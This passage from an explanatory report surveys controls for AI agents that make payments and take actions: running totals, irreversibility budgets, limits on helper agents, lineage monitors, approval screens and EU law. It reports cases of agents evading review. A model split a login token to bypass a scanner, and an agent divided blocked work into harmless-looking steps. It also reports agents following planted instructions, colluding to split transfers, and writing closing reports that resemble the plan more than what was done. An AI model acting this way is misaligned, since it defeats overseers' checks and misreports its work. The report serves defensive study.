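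*Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking payments that combines limits in a similar way. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. If that means a calendar month, the agent could pay $25,000 on June 30 and $23,000 on July 1, settling the $48,000 invoice in ten payments over two days. A rolling 30-day limit would prevent this because the June payments would still count on July 1.

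A company can also let the allowance refill gradually, so that the agent has no reset to wait for. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes this for an agent's access rights, but it works for money too. Suppose the allowance holds at most $10,000 and refills at $2,000 a day. Over any period, the agent can spend no more than it had at the start plus what the refill has added, so it would need at least 19 days to pay $48,000. But $2,000 a day is still $60,000 a month, so a company that couldn't afford to lose that much would also need a longer-term limit.

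For this invoice, the best total has no window. The gateway can require every payment to reference an invoice and apply the threshold to the invoice's full amount, so that even the first $9,600 payment waits. This fails if the supplier sends five separate invoices for $9,600 each, so the company still needs totals by supplier and by destination account.

### Splitting that nobody intended

Agents routinely break tasks into steps, and the steps may add up to something large without any attempt to avoid review. The US Army distinguishes deliberate splitting from such cases in its rules for people who hold government purchase cards. According to *Split Purchases*, a page of those rules, buyers make a split purchase if they already know what they need when they make the first purchase and deliberately divide it so that each part falls under a limit.

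A cardholder who fills a $6,000 request on Monday may order another $5,000 of goods from the same supplier on Wednesday if the customer asks for more. These are two purchases because the cardholder didn't know on Monday about Wednesday's request. If the total was known at the start and exceeds the limit, the orders count as one purchase, even if the buyer divides them among several shops, spreads them over several weeks or shares them with colleagues under the same supervisor. The same applies to a service whose monthly payments are small but whose known yearly cost is over the limit.

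This test may be easier to apply to an agent than to a person, because a good log records what the agent had read before it made the first payment. If it had already opened the $48,000 invoice, it had seen the total. That doesn't prove that it split the payment to avoid approval, since the supplier may have offered instalments.

Several small actions can do the same harm as one large one. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on each purchase of office supplies and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90, which brings the day's spending to $270, over the limit. All three pass because the company has only built a check on individual purchases. They call this a cumulative sum violation, and their remedy is to add the missing check on the daily total.

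A check can also exist but run too early. In another of their examples, an insurer's rules send any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the software clears the customer for an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run. Here the company needs to repeat the existing check on the final figure before it commits itself. (Both examples are invented, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is.)

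Kurady and colleagues also warn that a perfect record of payments doesn't help if the system groups them wrongly. If a supplier appears under three slightly different names, the gateway may keep three totals, each well under the limit.

### Charging for what can't be recovered

The totals so far have counted dollars paid, but spending $20,000 on goods the company can return is less dangerous than wiring $20,000 to a stranger. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a running total of what the company could permanently lose. Many agents share one budget, each action uses up part of it, and the system refuses any action that would exceed what remains.

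The charge for an action is a high estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other recovery. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, so a $20,000 purchase loses $5,000 on average. But recovery varies, so the system charges the 95th percentile of the loss, which the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. For this purchase, the charge is 52% of the price, or $10,400. A $250,000 budget therefore allows 24 such purchases, which would lose about $120,000 on average.

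Splitting a payment doesn't reduce the total charge. At the same rate, the $48,000 invoice uses $24,960 of budget as one payment, and five payments of $9,600 use $4,992 each, for the same total.

The system keeps a separate ledger for the agent, for the workflow it belongs to and for the whole organisation. Suppose an agent wants to make a $20,000 purchase and the ledgers look like this:

| Ledger | Budget | Already reserved or committed | With the new charge | Fits? |
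|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $30,000 | $12,000 | $22,400 | Yes |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $80,000 | $90,400 | Yes |
| Organisation | $250,000 | $245,000 | $255,400 | No |

The admission algorithm handles the request in four steps:

1. A pricing service outside the agent's control calculates the charge, here $10,400.
2. The system checks all three ledgers as a single operation, so that no other request can change them halfway through.
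3. If the charge would take any ledger over its budget, the system refuses the purchase and leaves every ledger as it was. That happens here because of the organisation's ledger.
4. If the charge fits everywhere, the system reserves it in all three ledgers and gives the agent a reservation number.

The agent can buy only after it has a reservation. The system marks the charge as committed if the purchase succeeds and releases the reservation if it fails. As in Peng's example of a shared daily limit, the reservation stops two agents from using the same remaining allowance.

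An agent could try to lower its charge by describing a final payment as refundable. To prevent this, a registry classifies each action using the tool, the request and, later, the receipt. If an action can't be identified, it gets the highest charge of any type that might apply. A person can still approve an action that the budget would not allow, but the charge goes to a separate allowance for exceptions, so the records show that somebody accepted the extra risk.

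### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can buy, and the organisation tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss in total. The agents buy independently for most of the simulated day, until a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. The published settings imply an expected total of about 125 proposed purchases during the short burst and about 24 during the rest of the day.

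In 300 runs with only the per-agent limits, the organisation exceeded its tolerance every time, and its losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. No agent broke a rule. With the shared budget, losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance and never exceeded it. (Zero failures in 300 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%.)

The gap grew with the number of agents:

| Agents | Loss with per-agent limits only, as a multiple of the tolerance |
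|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

The figure of 48 is less surprising than it looks, because twenty times as many agents as in the main test lost twenty times as much while the tolerance stayed at $250,000. An organisation with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses than one with 50. The figures still show that per-agent limits put no fixed ceiling on the total, since each new agent adds its own allowance.

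In a separate test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into parts small enough to pass the per-agent limits. All of it went through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, the agents moved $459,000, however finely they divided the transfer. When the system also stopped any one agent from using more than 5% of the budget, they moved $200,000. These are still large thefts, and the budget limits the damage from an attack without detecting it.

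A circuit breaker is a simpler alternative that halts every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance. It held total losses to 1.03 times the tolerance when they were visible instantly. But when losses took 50 time steps to appear, which is as long as the burst lasted, the total reached 2.2 times the tolerance. That was little better than having no shared limit. A company may not discover a bad payment until a supplier complains weeks later, so it can't count on seeing losses instantly.

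At the same level of safety, a budget that prices each kind of action separately let agents carry out 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap on total spending. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the kinds of action became more alike, so a company whose agent only pays similar invoices could reasonably use a simple cap on total spending.

The simulation assumes that a shared event makes many agents do the same thing. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same action affecting the outside world. This supports the assumption, but a planted instruction is an attack, and agents might respond less uniformly to ordinary news.

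### What the budget costs and where it fails

The most visible drawback is that the budget blocks some legitimate work. With the budget set equal to the tolerance, all the routine purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of the purchases in the burst did. The refused purchases may have been sensible, because prices really were rising. The burst also used up the budget, so later routine purchases had to wait until it was replenished. Doubling the budget would have let more purchases through, but losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs with the doubled budget.

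Dividing the budget between workflows helps. When one workflow went out of control, limiting it to 60% of the organisation's budget let a neighbouring workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%. Human approval also helps. Allowing up to 50 approved exceptions in each budget period restored 93% of the work after a burst and added $75,000 of exposure. But the simulation treats that exposure as accepted no matter how carefully the person reviewed the exceptions, so it doesn't account for approval fatigue.

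Parkinson and colleagues note that an attacker who hijacks an agent can deliberately use up its budget to block legitimate work. Nothing leaks and no money goes missing, but the company's suppliers don't get paid.

Charges can also be too low. When charges in the simulation were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. In the earlier example, a charge of $5,200 instead of $10,400 would allow 48 purchases rather than 24. Their average total loss would be $240,000, so slightly bad luck would take it past $250,000. Charging four times the correct amount is safe but almost useless, because only 5% of the proposed spending goes ahead. It makes sense to start with high charges, because staff will soon complain if they are too high, whereas nobody may notice that they are too low until the money has been lost.

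Even a correct estimate of the 95th-percentile loss can miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the system would charge nothing for it. An agent could take 25 such actions without using any of its budget, with about a 64% chance of at least one disaster. Charging the average loss across the worst 5% of outcomes, which is $800,000 here, avoids this problem. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that their design could use that measure instead. Pan and colleagues' system already counts only the worst 5% of outcomes when it draws down a risk budget over a single agent's steps.

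Mislabelling actions gets around the budget more directly. When the simulated attackers got non-refundable transfers labelled as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry is supposed to prevent this, but the company then depends on whoever maintains it.

Losses that rise together are harder to deal with because they can happen without anyone making a mistake or cheating. In one test, the event that set off the buying also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if a supplier stopped accepting cancellations. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed nothing wrong. If this happened to all 24 purchases in the example, the total loss would average $360,000, but the ledger would still show $249,600. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system detected the burst almost immediately.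 With a delay of five time steps in a 50-step burst, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not detecting the burst at all.

If the budget resets, it also has the same weakness as a daily payment limit. Attackers who spread a campaign over three budget periods got 72% of it through. A single longer-term ledger, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, didn't fix this because it either blocked everything or made no difference.

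All of these results come from a simulation in which the researchers knew the true distribution of losses and could use it to set the right charge. They acknowledge that this makes the budget look safer than it is. They also left out refunds, which would have freed some of the budget and reduced the burden on legitimate work. A real company would have to estimate its charges from past losses, and for many actions it would have too few to estimate from.

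### Proving that a quota holds

A company can have much stronger assurance if it only wants to enforce a fixed quota. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The agent submits each transfer as structured data, and the solver compares it with the rules and the total so far. If the daily quota is $500 and the agent has already sent $480, another $50 would bring the total to $530. This contradicts the quota rule, so the system blocks the transfer.

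This provably works because the total starts at zero and the system allows a transfer only if the new total is within the quota. The allowed transfers therefore cannot add up to more than the quota, however the agent divides the money. Another rule lets only someone with a high privilege level change the quota, which stops the agent from raising it.

In tests, the agents tried both to split transfers and to change the quota. For four of the five models that produced valid runs, a checker that looked at each request separately stopped half of the attacks. An AI judge stopped between 43% and 100%, depending on the model. The solver stopped them all and blocked no legitimate transfers. (Wu and colleagues label these figures "accuracy", but the figures fit the other published scores only if they mean the share of attacks stopped.) The solver took less than half a millisecond per decision, while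 the judge took about 15 seconds.

The perfect score adds little to the proof, because the attacks broke exactly the rules the researchers had written. For a single quota, the system could add up the transfers and compare the total with the limit, without a solver. A solver is more useful when several rules interact.

The proof also holds only if every transfer passes through the solver and the bank does exactly what the structured request describes. The mathematical model doesn't represent time, so it covers one day's total and can't rule out an agent that sends $500 every day for three months. The quota avoids the difficulty of estimating losses by counting money sent, but it therefore treats a refundable purchase the same as an irreversible transfer.

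### When an agent hands work to helpers

Many agents can start other agents to do part of a job. If the accounts agent has a $10,000 allowance and every helper receives a fresh copy of it, five helpers can pay $9,600 each and settle the $48,000 invoice without approval.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) prevents an agent from exceeding its limit by splitting spending among helpers, because it subtracts each helper's allowance from the parent's. If an accounts agent with $10,000 gives $2,000 to each of five helpers, it has nothing left for itself, and together they can still spend only $10,000. Concordat applies this to computing costs and tool calls, but the same subtraction works for payments. The subtraction needs careful programming. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10,000 could have "given" a helper minus $5,000 and had $15,000 to spend. Sikaroudi fixed this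 in the next version.

Alternatively, the whole family can draw on one allowance, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. This avoids leaving money with a helper that doesn't need it while another runs out. But one faulty helper can then spend everything, so a company might share the allowance but cap how much of it each helper can spend.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six separate ceilings, which avoids converting every kind of harm into dollars. They cover how many times agents can pass the work on, total blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing cost. A helper agent's ceilings cannot exceed its parent's, and its usage count starts at what the parent has already used. For example, if a parent has used 6 of its 10 units of blast radius and starts a helper with a ceiling of 8, the helper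 begins at 6 and has only 2 units left.

Muruaga proves that a helper can never reach more than its parent could. But the proof compares positions along one chain, so it doesn't by itself limit what several helpers can do at the same time. If the parent in the example started five helpers and each kept its own count, they could use 10 more units in total, although the parent had only 4 left. To prevent this, a company would need to keep one shared count and update it as each helper acts.

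In a test that allowed two irreversible effects, the system blocked an agent's third transfer. It also blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants Muruaga designed. The other one succeeded by spreading the work over two sessions, because the system keeps its history only for the current session. Parkinson and colleagues propose attaching the allowance to the owner's credentials instead, so that an agent couldn't get a new allowance by starting again. They support this only with an illustrative simulation, and Muruaga's tests are also synthetic, so neither shows how the limits would work in daily business.

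### Do agents split actions to avoid review?

Researchers programmed the simulated attackers to split their transfers, and Wu and colleagues told their agents to get around the quota. These tests can show whether a defence works against splitting, but not whether agents would try splitting on their own.

OpenAI's internal use of its own models provides evidence that a large action can sometimes escape notice by being split into small ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that broke up a login token so that an automated scanner would not recognise it. IT Brief reports that the model wrote openly that it was doing this to bypass the scanner, and that OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions. SecurityBrief describes another internal case, in which an agent that had been denied access divided its work into steps that each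 looked harmless. It eventually switched to an approach that complied with the restriction.

The agent's instructions partly caused the second incident. OpenAI found that their wording encouraged this behaviour, and changing the wording made similar incidents rarer but didn't eliminate them. A company should therefore check whether its instructions encourage an agent to finish a task by any means before concluding that the model is at fault.

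Neither case involved money or an approval threshold, and two incidents can't show how often agents do this. None of these sources documents a deployed agent that paid a bill in parts to avoid approval. Running totals are useful even without such an example, because an agent that buys office supplies as people ask for them can exceed a daily limit without trying to evade anything.

But a running total would not have stopped either of OpenAI's agents. The pieces of a login token have no amounts to add up, and each step of the other agent's work might have been acceptable in a different task.

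## How can a reviewer spot a harmful whole made of acceptable steps?

A company asks its accounts agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". While doing this, the agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor. The company lets the agent send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But the email would give the auditor the data that the company wanted to withhold.

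*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain cumulative violations, breaches that appear only when someone considers an action together with earlier ones. In a local violation, the request itself contains the evidence, as when an agent asks to email a prohibited recipient.

### What tiers and totals miss

A good tiering scheme would probably hold this email for approval, because it goes to an outsider and nobody can recall it. But the approver would see a request to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks like the task the company set. An email with the correct totals would use the same tool and go to the same person, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart by the stakes of the last step.

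A running total of money doesn't help either, because no money moves. Counting the records the agent has read doesn't help, because it has to read every invoice to work out the totals. A reviewer could find the problem here by opening the attachment, but that is less reliable when a file has thousands of lines or the agent has reworded the confidential part.

Different agents can also carry out the steps. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes the number 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check for the complete code doesn't flag either piece.

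Running totals work when the limit is a quantity. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. The agent, running Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step passed its own check. A guard that compared each step with the agent's stated purpose made little difference (20 of 60). A guard that tracked total disclosure stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. But the rule "summary totals only" restricts the kind of data that may leave, so the company also needs to know what the agent put into the file.

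### Recording where data came from

Lineage tracking records which files derive from which. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a program uses a log outside the agent's control to link files that the agent copied, shared or made from other files. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it. If the agent turned report.csv into a PDF and then zipped it, the zip file would still trace back to the raw invoice rows.

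Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's original instructions and returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The record is complete and the effect fits the instructions | The agent added up the rows and attached the totals |
| Violation | The record is complete and the effect breaks the instructions | The agent copied the rows into the attachment |
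| Unknown | Evidence is missing | The agent made the attachment with a program that the monitor couldn't observe |

"Unknown" is a separate verdict because missing evidence doesn't show that an action is safe or harmful. If the monitor treated gaps as "allowed", an attacker could get data out by sending it through an unobserved program. If it treated them as violations, staff would face accusations without evidence, and engineers might not notice that their logging was broken. After a "violation" verdict, the reviewer decides whether the instructions forbid the effect, but after an "unknown" verdict, somebody first has to find out what is in the file.

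The agent's own account can't replace this record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that an agent's closing report mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary can reasonably leave out routine steps. More concerning, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it did.

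### The cost of cautious ancestry

The inheritance rule is deliberately cautious, because it counts every input as an ancestor even if none of its content reached the new file. The correct totals also derive from the raw rows, so a rule that nothing derived from those rows may leave would block the email that the company asked for. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what it used. (Even a total can reveal a row, if a supplier sent only one invoice.)

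Restrictions also spread as work continues, a problem known as label creep. After an agent reads something sensitive, everything it writes may carry the "sensitive" label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this on thousands of random tasks. When agents had to pass information through one another, longer tasks caused more avoidable spread. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the share of restricted tool calls. But many calls remained restricted even when agents could communicate directly, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For the invoice task, engineers could check a simple program that adds up rows, and the company could then remove the label from the program's output.

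Other designs try to avoid unnecessary labels. *SPIDES* (2026) labels the individual elements of a web page, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has agents consider the labels when they plan, so they can skip reading content they don't need. Both needed fewer human approvals than earlier defences.

Trackers can also miss the influence of untrusted content, especially when a model rewrites what it has read. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), Cai, Wen and colleagues built 400 scenarios, and in half of them untrusted content influenced a sensitive action. FIDES, a tracker that relies mainly on labels and known paths between tools, flagged 108 of those 200 scenarios and 106 of the other 200, which is hardly better than guessing. This matters in practice because Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES was available in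 its Agent Framework.

A tracker that also compares meaning, and tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect content, missed 13 and raised 16 false alarms. Most of its misses came after repeated rewording or when an agent stored information and used it later. Cai and colleagues designed both this tracker and the benchmark, and the benchmark tests a finer judgment than FIDES is designed to make. Their tracker also runs after the agent has finished, so it can help a later review but can't stop an email from being sent.

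### What the monitor caught

Hossain and colleagues combined their monitor with an approval screen in a system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. They first tested the monitor alone on 240 checkpoints, each the moment just before a consequential action.

| Checkpoints | "Violation" | "Unknown" | "Allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 violating | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| 120 harmless | 5 | 2 | 113 |

The monitor detected 89.2% of the 120 violations. A gate that also blocks unknowns would stop 113 of them, and its miss rate and false-block rate would both be 5.8%. The monitor recognised 95% of local violations but only 86% of cumulative ones. The violating checkpoints were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent cases would.

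Next, Hossain and colleagues ran two small models as agents, with and without a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns.

| Agent | Unsafe effects in 120 attacked runs, gate off | Gate on | Harmless tasks completed of 120, gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 (43.3%) | 6 (5.0%) | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58 (48.3%) | 7 (5.8%) | 110 | 106 |

The gate prevented about 88% of the unsafe effects for each agent, but it also stopped four harmless tasks. That is a good tradeoff when half of the runs are attacks, but attacks are much rarer in real work. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints were violations, a gate with the same error rates would stop about 9 of them along with 58 harmless actions.

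The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between files and only 16 without its memory of earlier events. When it couldn't compare the effect with the user's instructions, it caught 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. Without that comparison, a monitor can detect that invoices are sensitive but not whether the user allowed the agent to send them.

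The monitor also did much worse when only part of the activity was recorded. It caught 51 of the 80, and blocking unknowns cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 83% to 77%. When attacks were modified to evade the monitor, its catches fell to 60. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who kept adapting might do better.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues also tested how well people make these decisions. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four screens. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

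| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The tool's full details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | The user's instructions and every event in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Linked summary | The same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

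The linked summary starts by quoting the user's restriction. It lists the exact tool, file and recipient beside the file's history. Directly above the buttons, it states that the agent built the email's attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events that support that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare its effect with the restriction.

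Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence, and organising it into a summary may not have helped further. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

Legitimate approvals fell too, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Taking the raw percentages at face value, suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. Reviewers using the summary would stop about one more of them than reviewers using the log, but would also refuse about 17 more legitimate requests. (People who expected few unsafe requests would probably refuse less often, and approval fatigue could then become the bigger problem.)

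At 33 seconds each, these reviews are practical for ten payments a day but not for 1,000 actions.

For the accounts agent, the payment screen could use lineage to display a line such as "This account number came from an email received on Tuesday." Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* similarly suggests that approval dialogs highlight where untrusted data came from or who would newly receive information. Commercial products offer less help. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026 and found that they tended to rely on either frequent prompts or automatic reviewers that gave users little insight or control.

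### Showing effects instead of commands

Showing the exact command can also mislead a reviewer when the command's effect depends on other files. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can redefine it to delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the code behind the command was harmful in only one task of each pair. Their system runs the command in a sandbox, tells an AI approver what changed, and undoes the changes if the approver rejects them.

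When the approver saw only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report of actual effects, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because it needed to see what the command did to be confident that it was safe.

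This method doesn't suit an email to an auditor, because nobody can send one as a trial and then undo it, so the reviewer needs a preview. In the student study *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly everyone was dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who split a harmful change across several harmless-looking commands, so their results don't show whether reporting each command's effects would expose a cumulative violation.

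### When the summary is wrong

Every summary in the volunteers' study was correct, but a real monitor will sometimes get the history wrong. If a gate has already blocked the violations the monitor recognised, most of the unsafe requests that reach a person will be ones the monitor misjudged, and its summaries will make them look safe. The approver therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the monitor, such as the attachment itself.

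*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a tool meant to help reviewers can also make them more confident in wrong answers. Twelve people checked an agent's answers, sometimes using a screen that linked each requirement to evidence and marked whether the agent had met it. The marks repeated the agent's own mistakes. People found errors faster with this screen, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance in such a small study. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with this screen and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

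An ordinary log can mislead people too. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it even though the basket contained only two.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. A company could add such summaries to the errors it already plants to measure its reviewers.

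Long chains of dependencies may need a different display. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the full log. That is about the usual rate for the summary, but in these cases it gave no advantage over the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress too much, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. For the zip file, a diagram could show "invoice rows → report.csv → PDF → zip file → auditor", with each arrow linked to the event that created it.

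### Harm that no single run reveals

Sometimes even a complete history of the task isn't enough for a reviewer to spot the harm. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers one free slot when the user has an ordinary meeting and a different one when the meeting is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but someone who learned the pattern could work out when the user has an interview.

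Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time can't catch this without false alarms. Each run complies with the rule on its own, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run can't flag either one. A cautious monitor could block every reply after the assistant reads the private reasons, but it would block harmless replies too.

When nine AI models reviewed such cases step by step, eight approved every step and the ninth blocked only a few. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine recognised the problem every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak the private reason in any of 80 test runs, but a monitor that saw only one run at a time couldn't have confirmed that.

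The simplest remedy is to give the assistant a calendar that lists only "free" and "busy", so its offers can't depend on why someone is busy. The company can treat the invoices similarly. One agent reconciles them, a fixed program adds up the rows, and a separate agent that receives only the totals writes to the auditor.

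## Who sets the tiers, and when may they be relaxed?

So far the company has made every choice about its accounts agent, from the $100 payment limit to who may see raw invoice rows. The law restricts these choices less than one might expect, because most official statements about agents are advice and the strictest binding rules do not apply yet.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law on overseeing AI, and its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays bills usually isn't, even if it can send $400,000. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveys common agents and classes an accounting agent as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026)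 likewise concludes that most agents fall under the Act but not necessarily in the high-risk class. Adding a human approver doesn't change the class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a consequence of high-risk status, not a way to avoid it.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the provider to build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life. *Article 14* requires the provider to design it so that people can understand, override and stop it, with oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose competent overseers, give them real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at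 least six months.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that an overseer under Article 14 must be able to intervene but need not take part in each decision, and that someone who approves results without examining them provides no meaningful oversight. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even that requirement has exceptions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still fail to support oversight. For example, nobody could judge from the entry "applicant 211 rejected" whether the rejection was fair.

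These duties start later than the dates originally set in the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new start dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

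### When review afterwards is not enough

Nannini and colleagues distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen and monitoring the system continuously. They argue that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough if the provider's risk assessment finds that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must then allow someone to intervene in time, for example through a confirmation prompt or an undo function. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the law doesn't require approval in advance.

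An employer might use an agent to send rejection emails to job applicants. If the employer reviews the rejections within two days and keeps the job open for two weeks, it can still invite back anyone the agent wrongly rejected. If it fills the job the next morning, the review comes too late to help them, and a person should probably check the rejections before they go out.

The same test gives a less obvious answer for the accounts agent. Losing $400,000 could ruin a small firm, but a company's money isn't on the Act's list of things that oversight must protect. The company needs the approval gate to protect itself from such a loss, whether or not the law requires one.

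### Binding rules and advice

| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act on logging and oversight | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covers high-risk systems only |
| AI Act on transparency | Binding since August 2026 | People who deal with an agent should generally know that it is an AI |
| EU data protection law | Binding | The company needs a lawful basis for using personal data |
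| EU product liability directive | Countries must adopt it by December 9, 2026 | Producers can be liable for damage from defective software |
| Spanish data protection authority's "rule of 2" | Guidance | Some combinations of abilities need human oversight |
| Advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners | Advice | Organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks |

The European Commission has said little specifically about agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions cover them but describes the Commission's views as "only preliminary".

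The Spanish rule is more specific. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects individuals. An accounts agent that reads invoices from strangers, holds the bank details of self-employed suppliers and pays them does all three. The rule helps the company decide whether the agent needs oversight, but it doesn't distinguish a $40 payment from a $400,000 one, so the company still needs tiers.

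The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities come closer to a tiering scheme, since they recommend matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility. They say the deployer should decide how much autonomy to grant and when to extend or restrict it, and should revisit that decision while the agent operates. The advice is voluntary, but a company that ignored it might have trouble justifying that choice after an accident.

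### Four parties with different incentives

The developer, the deploying organisation, the user and any third party affected by an action could each have a say in setting the tiers. They differ in what they know and what they could lose.

| Party | What it knows best | What it gains from a looser tier | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model tends to fail | More use of its product | Its reputation and some liability |
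| Deploying organisation | Its money, suppliers and staff | Faster work and fewer reviews | Its own losses |
| User | What the task was meant to achieve | An earlier finish | Blame if something goes wrong |
| Affected outsider | How the action could hurt them | Usually nothing | Their money, data or time |

The developer has the best evidence about the model but can't know that Ames Paper never changes its bank. It also has a reason to limit permission prompts, because customers dislike them. Its defaults may still be right, and Anthropic has published evidence for its own, but a company should remember that the developer doesn't bear most of the loss from a bad payment.

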